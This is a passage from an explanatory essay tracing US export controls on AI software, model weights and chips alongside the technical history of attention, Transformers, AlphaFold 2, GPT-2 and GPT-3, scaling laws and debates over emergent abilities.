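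The United States submitted its proposal in 2020, but the pandemic kept the Wassenaar countries from formally meeting that year. The bureau therefore extended the control to 6 January 2022 in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explained that the countries held only limited talks in 2021 and did not discuss the proposal sufficiently. It extended the control to 6 January 2023, the last extension the bureau could make unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security determined that another was in the national interest and published the decision.

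No such decision followed. The bureau's list of its rules for that year, *Published 2023*, includes neither an extension nor a permanent control on this software. In June 2026 the official table of temporary items, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gave 6 January 2023 as the end date, and its amendment history stopped at January 2022. The entry's presence in the table is little evidence that the control is still in force, since the table also lists an epoxy for hiding components from X-rays, whose control ended in 2016. Under the terms of the rule, the software became EAR99 when the date passed, and the company in the example could then have sold its full program to most of the world without a licence.

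### From software to chips

Before the 0D521 control expired, the Bureau of Industry and Security had changed its main target. In October 2022 it imposed controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them, to restrict China's ability to modernise its military. The bureau's *FY 2023 Annual Report* credits its research under the 2018 emerging-technology law with helping to develop these controls.

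Chips have several advantages as a target. A chip that can train a convolutional network can also train a Transformer, so the control does not go out of date when engineers change architectures. Chips are physical objects that have to be shipped, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Officials can tighten or loosen the control without redefining it. In January 2026, for example, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China, up to the level of Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

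By controlling chips, the government lost the 2020 rule's connection to a particular use. The same chips can train a weapons system or a film recommender, and a licensing officer cannot tell which from the hardware. Chip controls are also a poor substitute for the 2020 rule. AlexNet was trained on two chips made for video games, and a network that detects one type of vehicle does not need a data centre. Restrictions on the most powerful chips therefore make very large training runs harder but do little to control a program that detects missile launchers, which 0D521 did cover.

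### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau's AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created classification 4E091 for model weights. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the classification covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used more than 10^26 operations.

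Controlling weights is attractive because they are the result of all the computation, so anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without paying for the training or owning the chips that did it. The control also applied regardless of a model's architecture or purpose. But weights are a file, which people can copy across a border without going through customs. The classification also left out published weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a licence after that point would achieve little. That left models whose owners already had commercial reasons to guard them, although a licence requirement could still stop an owner from deliberately sending them abroad.

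Licensing model weights, unlike licensing chips, also raises the constitutional question of whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

The control on model weights was never enforced. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury described companies judging for themselves how much risk the unenforced rule posed. In February 2026 the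 bureau sent a partial repeal to the White House for review, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed 4E091 on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The United States thus no longer has a general export classification for model weights, but the government can still act against particular models. In 2026 it restricted exports of some of Anthropic's models, then lifted the restrictions after enhanced safeguards, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Such decisions can respond to what a model can do, but other developers cannot easily predict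 whether their own models will be restricted.

### Rented chips

The November 2026 rule mainly concerns a weakness in the chip controls: companies in China can rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers that meet certain conditions.

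"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work across connected sites.

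This closes much of the gap, but it is more complicated than controlling hardware. A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and exporters have to find out what the data centre will do with the chips. The type of use also matters again, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A company that rents a thousand chips to recommend videos can use them to train something else, and checking how it used the chips is much harder than counting them.

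## Attention and machine translation

The image Transformers that fell outside the 2020 export control descend from systems for translating sentences. Their central mechanism, attention, lets a network weigh the parts of its input by their relevance to the current step. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention to translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) because translation networks did badly on long sentences.

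### One vector for a whole sentence

Most translation networks at the time had two parts. An encoder took in the source sentence one word at a time, and a decoder then produced the translation one word at a time. Both were recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers called a hidden state from each step to the next. If x_t is the t-th word, the encoder computes

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

so each state depends on all the words up to that point. In the simplest design, the decoder received only the last state. This was a vector of fixed length, for example 1,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

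Earlier work had shown that these networks got rapidly worse as sentences got longer, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the fixed-length vector was the cause. One of their test sentences concerned a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, "based on his status as a health care worker". A network without attention translated the beginning correctly but translated this phrase as the French for "based on his state of health".

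### Scores, weights and a weighted sum

Bahdanau and colleagues kept all of the encoder's states instead of only the last one, and added a second recurrent network that processed the sentence backwards. Joining the two networks' states gives each source word j a vector h_j that reflects the words on both sides of it. Before producing word i of the translation, the decoder goes through three steps.

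1. A small neural network a compares the decoder's current state s_{i−1} with each source word's vector and gives a score: e_ij = a(s_{i−1}, h_j).
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik).
3. The decoder adds up the source vectors in proportion to their weights: c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j.

The decoder picks the next word using c_i, its own state and the word it has just produced. It then computes new scores for the word after that.

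The French for "European Economic Area" is "zone économique européenne", which reverses the word order. If the scores are 2 for "Area", 1 for "Economic" and 0 for "European" when the decoder is about to produce "zone", their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the decoder works mostly from the vector for "Area". For the next French word, the largest weight should move to "Economic". These scores are invented, but the trained network's weights did move backwards through the English phrase in this way.

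The network learned which English words correspond to which French ones only from pairs of translated sentences. A small change in any score changes the final loss smoothly, so backpropagation can train the scoring network together with the rest of the model. Spreading the weight over several words also helps with phrases like "the man". The French article depends on the noun that follows, and the network could produce "l'homme" because it put weight on both English words.

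### Results with and without attention

Bahdanau and colleagues trained their networks on 348 million words of English and French text and tested them on 3,003 sentences from news articles. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translation. They trained each design once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. For comparison, they ran Moses, a conventional system that assembles translations from a table of phrases.

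| System | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, sentences with only known words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

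Attention added between seven and nine points on the full test set. The attention network trained only on short sentences beat the plain network trained on longer ones. The plain networks' scores fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the attention network trained on 50-word sentences showed no decline, even at 50 words and above. This is good evidence that the fixed-length vector was the problem. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the attention network also had the second encoder, but the plain 50-word network made about twice as many passes through the data in the same training time.

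Moses still scored well above the neural networks on the full test set, mainly because they had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words per language. On sentences without unknown words, the longest-trained attention network scored slightly higher than Moses, even though Moses had also used 418 million words of extra text in a single language.

The inventors expected less of attention than LeCun had of convolutional networks. Their method computes a weight for every source word each time it produces a new word. This was practical for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but they warned that it "may limit the applicability of the proposed scheme to other tasks". Engineers are still trying to reduce this computation, but it limited the spread of attention much less than the inventors feared. Alex Graves had already used a similar but more restricted mechanism to generate handwriting in 2013, an early sign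 that attention could be useful beyond translation.

### The Transformer

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept attention and removed the recurrent networks, mainly to speed up training. A recurrent network needs its result for each word before it can compute the next, so a 50-word sentence takes 50 steps in a row, however many processors are available. Without recurrence, a computer can process all the positions at once. The decoder can also work this way during training, because the correct translation is already known, but a mask must stop each position from using later words. In use, the decoder still produces one word at a time.

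In their design, the Transformer, words in the same sentence attend to each other, which is known as self-attention. The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares each word's query with every word's key, then uses the results to weight the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

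Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The product QKᵀ contains the scores, the softmax turns them into weights, and multiplying by V gives the weighted sums. These are the same three steps as in 2014, except that a simple product has replaced the small scoring network.

The number d_k is the length of each key. Long keys tend to give large scores, which put nearly all the weight on one word, and backpropagation can then make only very small adjustments. In the Transformer d_k is 64, so the network divides each score by 8, the square root of d_k. Scores of 16, 8 and 0 would give the first word more than 99.9% of the weight, but dividing them by 8 gives the 2, 1 and 0 of the earlier example.

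The Transformer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side in each attention layer. Using a single head lowered the score on a German translation test by 0.9 BLEU. Attention ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same set of word vectors. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a vector encoding the word's position to each word's vector. They computed these position vectors from sines and cosines, and found that learned ones worked equally well.

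Self-attention takes less computation than recurrence for short inputs but more for long ones. For n words with vectors of length d, a self-attention layer needs on the order of n² × d operations, compared with n × d² for a recurrent layer. With vectors of 512 numbers and a sentence of 50 words, the self-attention layer needs about 1.3 million operations and the recurrent layer about 13 million. For a text of 10,000 words, the self-attention layer would need about 20 times as many operations as the recurrent one.

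### Translation scores and a parsing test

On English-to-German translation, the large Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier system, which combined several networks. On English-to-French, it scored 41.8, compared with 41.29 for the best earlier combination, although one passage of the paper gives the Transformer's score as 41.0.

Training the large model took 3.5 days on eight graphics chips, or about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. The French combination had needed about 50 times as many. A single convolutional network had trained for German on less than half the large Transformer's compute, but it scored three points lower. The small Transformer was more efficient for German, beating every earlier system with 3.3 × 10^18 operations, but on French it scored below all the earlier systems listed. Even the large model used only about a four-millionth of the training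 compute threshold in California's vetoed bill.

Vaswani and colleagues also tried the architecture on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. They trained a new Transformer on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and adjusted only a few settings. It scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 90.4 for the Berkeley Parser, which was built for parsing, and 91.7 for the best system trained on the same data. With about 17 million additional sentences, it reached 92.7, compared with 93.3 for the best parser of any kind. These results were an early sign that an architecture designed for translation would transfer to other tasks.

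"Attention Is All You Need", published in June 2017, announces plans to extend the Transformer to "input and output modalities other than text" and mentions images, audio and video. Readers could have known then that its inventors meant to use the architecture well beyond language. The inventors thought such large inputs might need a restricted form of attention, in which each position is compared only with nearby ones.

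The paper's conclusion does not discuss training one model and using it for many jobs. Noam Shazeer, a co-author, later told the AI newsletter The Batch, in *AI Transformed*, that he had been "very pleasantly surprised by transfer learning". He dated this to BERT, a Google language model that developers could cheaply fine-tune for many tasks after one expensive training run. The inventors had published their expectation that people would retrain the architecture for new kinds of data, but the reuse of trained models surprised at least one of them.

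### Images as sequences of patches

Applying self-attention directly to pixels takes too much computation. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and comparing each with every other requires about 2.5 billion scores per head in every layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) avoided this by cutting the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which reduces the scores to about 38,000.

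The Vision Transformer converts each image patch into a vector with one learned matrix, adds a position vector and passes the sequence to a standard Transformer encoder, as if the patches were words. An extra learned vector at the start of the sequence collects the information for classifying the image. The team wanted to make "the fewest possible modifications" to the Transformer and took two of their three model sizes from BERT.

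The position vectors initially contained no information about which patches were next to each other. The network learned this from the training images, and after training, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors. Some heads in the early layers put most of their weight on nearby patches, much like the local receptive fields that LeCun had built into the postcode reader by hand. Other heads in those layers drew on most of the image.

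A network that has to learn such things needs more examples. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the Vision Transformer on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. A small Vision Transformer also did much worse than a slightly slower convolutional network when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when both were trained on 90 million.

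The largest Vision Transformer was trained on 303 million images from a private Google collection and reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. A convolutional network trained on the same collection reached 87.54%, and the previous record was about 88.5%. The gain over the record was tiny, but training took 2,500 core-days on Google's chips, compared with 12,300 for the previous record holder. In a more controlled comparison, Vision Transformers matched the accuracy of convolutional networks with a quarter to half of the compute.

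### Protein structures

Proteins required much bigger changes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists can spend months or years determining one shape by experiment. *Before and after AlphaFold2*, a review of the field, explains that DeepMind's first AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict the distances between amino acids. Its successor, AlphaFold 2, used attention instead.

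*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a 2020 contest to predict unpublished protein structures. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

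A standard Transformer takes in a single sequence, while AlphaFold 2 works on two tables. The first has a row for each related protein found in sequence databases and a column for each position in the chain. Positions that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. The second table has an entry for every pair of amino acids. Attention runs along the rows and columns of these tables, which takes less computation than comparing every entry with every other.

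Jumper and colleagues also built geometry into the network. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network uses its entries for A and B and for B and C when it updates its entry for A and C. Another component, invariant point attention, attaches points in space to the queries, keys and values and computes part of each score from the distances between these points. Turning or moving the whole protein does not change the result.

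Attention was not essential to every part of this design. For the triangles, the team also developed an operation that takes less computation and does not use attention. Networks with only that operation still made highly accurate predictions, as did networks with only the attention version, and networks with both did best.

The built-in geometry mattered because biologists had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins. Jumper and colleagues say the geometric assumptions produced a network that "learns far more efficiently from the limited data". They also had an earlier version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, then trained a new version on the known structures and the most confident predictions. A training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's chips, or about 1,400 core-days, a little over half of what the largest Vision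 Transformer needed.

### Why attention suits so many kinds of data

An attention layer takes a list of vectors and combines them according to their contents. Engineers designed convolutional layers for inputs whose neighbours are related, and recurrent layers for inputs that come in a meaningful order, but attention layers depend on neither property. If order or position matters, engineers can add it to the vectors, as a place in a sentence, a square in a picture or a point in space. They can therefore use attention on almost anything they can divide into pieces and describe with numbers.

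Attention also helps a model connect distant parts of its input. A Transformer can combine information from opposite corners of an image in its first layer, while a convolutional network needs several layers to do so. The strength of the connection in a Transformer depends on the input, whereas a convolutional network applies the same weights to every image.

When an architecture has fewer built-in assumptions, the model has to learn more from its training data, as the Vision Transformer's results with 9 million and 90 million images show. AlphaFold 2 suggests that engineers do better to put some assumptions back when data are scarce. The weighting mechanism was the general part of the technique, and what people had to build around it ranged from almost nothing for images to years of specialised work for proteins.

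In each case, people trained a new model for a particular job. Rules about uses work well for such models, as they did for convolutional networks. A 2017 rule about translation software would not have covered the protein predictor, but this seems reasonable, since a mistranslated contract and a wrong protein structure cause different problems.

### Did the hardware choose the Transformer?

A rival explanation is that the Transformer succeeded partly because it suited the available hardware and software. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that some research ideas win for this reason, even if other ideas are better. Vaswani and colleagues preferred simple products to the older scoring network partly because fast code for matrix multiplication already existed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues could use existing language software for images "almost out of the box", while several more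 specialised kinds of image attention needed complex engineering to run well on the same chips.

Such an advantage can reinforce itself. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if chip designers optimise for Transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives that could be better in the long run. One example is text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of producing it word by word. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for planned hardware and so creating a market for it.

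The hardware explanation is convincing for why the Transformer replaced recurrent networks, since its inventors said they dropped recurrence to make better use of parallel chips. It explains less about convolutional networks, which also run well on those chips and had been using them for several years before the Transformer. In the controlled image comparison, Transformers needed fewer arithmetic operations than convolutional networks, an advantage that chip speed cannot explain.

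However, Google DeepMind found in 2023 that convolutional networks can match image Transformers when given a similar amount of computation, which suggests that the Transformer's advantage in images was modest. Investment may then explain much of the switch to Transformers. A laboratory that has already paid for fast Transformer code and people who know how to use it has good reason to try the same architecture on its next problem. To predict the switch, a forecaster in 2017 would have needed to follow chips and spending as well as research papers.

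### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still looking for alternatives to standard attention because the computation it requires grows with the square of the input's length. *The End of Transformers* (2025), a survey of such work, treats this growth as a significant bottleneck and considers whether pure-attention models might lose their dominance. Memory is also a problem, because a language model has to store keys and values for all the earlier text while it generates more.

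Several alternatives return to a form of recurrence, redesigned so that training can still run in parallel. Their hidden state stays the same size however long the text gets, so they need much less memory. But as Raschka explains in *hybrid attention*, a fixed-size state has to compress earlier words rather than store each one separately. This is essentially the problem that Bahdanau and colleagues set out to solve in 2014.

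Models without any attention have stayed fairly small. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the best-known early examples, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and their ability to handle long texts was limited or largely untested. The largest open-weight models of 2025, from DeepSeek R1 to MiniMax-M2, were still Transformers with variants of the original attention, as Raschka notes in *Beyond Standard LLMs*.

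Developers increasingly combine recurrent and attention layers in one model. Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 recurrent layers and 12 attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in such models the attention layers retrieve information from earlier in the text, and the recurrent layers help build the queries that determine what the attention layers retrieve.

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, found no hybrids among six publicly documented language models released in 2022 and 2023, nine among 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among 27 from 2026 up to September. These numbers overstate the return of recurrence, because some of the hybrids only combine full attention with attention to nearby words. The researchers also chose which models to include, and the sample leaves out models whose makers keep the design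 secret.

Tan and colleagues also examined 11 leading open-weight models. In five of them, most of the attention-type layers are recurrent, but all 11 keep some attention to look up earlier text. Development has also changed direction. The Chinese company MiniMax started with hybrids, went back to full attention, and then adopted a version that skips many of the comparisons.

A rule that defined its scope by method and covered Transformers would now have the same problem as the 2020 export control. Its drafters would have to decide whether a model like Qwen3-Next, which uses attention in a quarter of its layers, counts as a Transformer, and developers could change that proportion in their next release.

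## Next-word prediction and speech recognition

The researchers who adapted the Transformer from sentences to images and proteins trained a new model for each task. Language models became general in a different way. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a text. For about forty years it was one component of speech recognisers and translation systems, where it helped choose between candidate sentences. Researchers then found that a large enough language model could translate and answer questions without the other components.

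### A component of speech recognisers

From the early 1970s Frederick Jelinek led a group at IBM that treated speech recognition as a problem in probability. Given a recording, their machine looked for the word sequence W with the highest value of

P(sound given W) × P(W)

The first factor, the probability that someone saying W would produce that recording, came from a model of how words sound. The second, the probability that someone would say W at all, came from the language model. By Bayes' rule, the W with the largest product is also the most probable W given the recording.

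Suppose someone dictates a sentence that could be either "it was a grade A" or "it was a grey day". With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate W | P(sound given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was a grade A | 0.003 | 0.000001 | 3 × 10^-9 |
| it was a grey day | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 4 × 10^-8 |

The recording fits "grade A" slightly better, but the machine prints "grey day" because its product is about 13 times larger.

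If the speaker was describing a box of eggs, this is a mistake. IBM's language model was a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it, so it could hardly have avoided the mistake. To do so, a model would have to use the subject of the whole memo and some information about how people grade eggs. Past a certain point, predicting the next word better requires facts about the world as well as about grammar.

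Even with only two words of context, many word combinations never appeared in the text the group counted. Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer reported in 1983 that they had counted the trigrams, or three-word sequences, in 1.5 million words of patent text. In further text from the same collection, 23% of the trigrams were new. They had to give unseen trigrams a small probability, because otherwise the system would have ruled out good sentences.

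The sound model needed expensive transcribed recordings, while the language model needed only text and contained nothing specific to sound. Around 1990, members of the same group put a language model into a translation system, which looked for the English sentence with the highest value of P(French given English) × P(English). To test the language model alone, they shuffled the words of 38 short English sentences and used it to search for the most probable order. It recovered 24 sentences exactly and put another 8 into an order that kept the meaning.

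By then it was fairly clear that a language model could help any system that produced text. But the model only ranked candidate outputs, and another component always determined the task.

### Perplexity

In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured the predictability of English by having people guess hidden text one character at a time. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject's first guess was right 79 times. He estimated that a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters needs only about 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information to identify the next one, compared with 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely.

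Jelinek's group introduced a related measure, perplexity, in 1977 to describe how hard a recognition task was. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and gives "chocolate" some probability. A program does the same for every word in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

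log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(word i given the words before it)

This average is also the loss that training is meant to lower. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. If the perplexity is 100, the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among 100 equally likely words.

### From word counts to neural networks

A trigram model treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols, so sentences about cats do not improve its predictions about dogs. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues replaced the trigram model's word counts with a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers and learns these lists along with its other weights. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. After training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom", such a network can give a reasonable probability to a sentence about a dog running in a room. On a collection of about a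 million words, its perplexity (lower is better) was 252, compared with 312 for the best model based on counts. On 14 million words of news, the gap was smaller, 109 against 117, and training took three weeks on 40 processors.

In 2010, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues brought neural language models back to speech recognition with a recurrent network, which has no fixed limit on how many earlier words can affect a prediction. On recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, the network reduced word errors by about 18% compared with a count-based model trained on the same text.

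Both teams measured success by perplexity or by errors in another task, and neither proposed to use the language model alone. A few people had already argued that predicting text well would require general intelligence. Since 2006, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, based on this theory. Compression and prediction are the same problem, because a program that predicts well can give short codes to likely words. The theory was therefore public more than a decade before GPT-2, but people could not use it to predict how large a model would have to be or which abilities would come first.

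### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2, published in February 2019, was a Transformer with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Alec Radford and colleagues then tested it by giving it text whose natural continuation was the answer. To get a translation, they gave it several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then a new English sentence and an equals sign.

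GPT-2 translated poorly. From English to French it scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than substituting words from a bilingual dictionary. It did better from French to English, at 11.5. The team was surprised that it could translate at all, because they had removed non-English pages from the training data. They later found that about 10 megabytes of French remained, much of it in quotations. On questions people had typed into Google, GPT-2 was right only 4.1% of the time, but on the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63% of the time.

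GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights. It was trained with the same objective on a larger collection of text, about 93% of it English. Tom Brown and colleagues tested it with an instruction alone and with worked examples in the prompt. The examples did not change the weights, so the same model translated sentences and answered quiz questions.

| Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | Best system trained for the task |
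|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 25.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Questions from Google searches | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| Trivia questions | – | 64.3% | 71.2% | 68.0% |

The French-to-English result is less impressive than it looks. Brown and colleagues doubted that the 35.0 they found in the literature was the best available score. The English-to-French score is a better guide. It is above the 28.45 that Bahdanau's longest-trained attention network reached in 2014 and just below the score of the conventional Moses system, although the comparison is rough because researchers compute BLEU differently. The model was not built for translation, but it had roughly caught up with the specialised systems of six years earlier.

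With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 also solved all the two-digit additions in its test, about 80% of the three-digit ones and about 9% of the five-digit ones. Memorization explains little of this, because the team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the network was calculating.

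GPT-3 is an example of the second route to capability spillover, and inspectors would have had no translation product to examine before its release. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered GPT-3, which used about 1/300 of that amount.

### Why predicting text rewards other skills

Web text contains sums with their answers, sentences quoted in two languages, legal questions followed by rulings, and detective stories whose last page names the murderer. In each case, a model that can work out what comes next will give the right word a higher probability. The loss function rewards any internal calculation that improves the average prediction, even though it has no term for arithmetic or French, and a large network trained on enough text can hold many such calculations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing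 the intelligence that comes from training such a predictor (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller disputed part of this argument in 2020. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. To illustrate this, they imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When one islander asks for help fighting off a bear, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never connected the words to the things they refer to.

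Kenneth Li and colleagues found evidence against the strong version of this claim in 2022. They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then recover the positions of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they edited those numbers to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match.

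In a 2024 experiment, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the turn-by-turn directions of New York taxi rides, and it nearly always produced valid routes. But the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that could not exist, and the network did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. A rough map was enough for ordinary rides, and a better one would have reduced the training loss very little. Similarly, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

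These results are consistent with each other if training reinforces whatever helps the model predict the training text, which is sometimes a general method and sometimes a shortcut. The argument explains why language models should acquire many abilities, but it is much less useful for predicting which ones or how reliable they will be.

### Scaling laws

The loss itself turned out to be easy to forecast. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that, as long as the size of the network and the amount of text grew suitably, the loss L followed a simple function of training compute C:

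L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89. The trend held over seven orders of magnitude. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute.

In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making networks too large for the amount of text used to train them. They demonstrated this with a model of 70 billion weights that outperformed one of 280 billion with the same training compute. Their formula for predicting a model's error has a minimum above zero, because no model can remove all the uncertainty in text.

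The constants in such laws depend on the data and methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text improved benchmark results as much as using 12 times more compute, and better model recipes as much as using 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, reaching the same results in 2025 took about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019. Patel and Han worked at around 10^19 operations, so the figure may not hold for the largest models, but any gain of this kind means that developers can train more capable models each year while staying under a fixed compute threshold.

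### Emergent abilities

A model's abilities can change greatly while its loss curve stays smooth. Suppose that the answer to a sum occurs once in every 100,000 tokens of text, and that the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. Its loss on each of those tokens falls by ln 10, or about 2.3. Averaged over all the text, the loss falls by about 0.000023, which is too little for anyone looking at the loss to notice that the model has learned to add.

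In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that they called emergent, meaning absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Arithmetic was a leading example. GPT-3 models scored near zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at about 10^23. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

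Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from the choice of metric. The usual test gave credit only if the whole answer was right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets a five-digit answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit, this rises to 17%, at 90% to 59% and at 99% to 95%. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the curve became much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

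This account of the arithmetic results is convincing, but it is of limited use to regulators. A bank needs the whole number to be right, and a program that is nearly correct usually doesn't run. To forecast the jump, someone would have to know which ability to look for, choose the right partial score, and measure it on smaller models beforehand.

Later evidence supports parts of both positions. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But on a test of judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, while GPT-4 got nearly everything right. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on several tests stayed near chance until a model's loss fell below about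 2.2, whatever its size, even when they used metrics that gave partial credit. This suggests that some of the jumps are real, though loss predicts where they occur more consistently than size does. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning small models on a task made the ability appear at a smaller scale, which let them forecast some jumps in models trained with up to about four times as much compute. That is useful warning, but a developer can increase compute fourfold in a single new model.

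Forecasts based on loss have also overestimated the cost of a capability. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) estimated from the scaling laws that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of world output. The estimate was for a model whose text a judge could no longer tell from a person's, which is a much stricter condition than writing a paper worth reading.

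### OpenAI's loss figures

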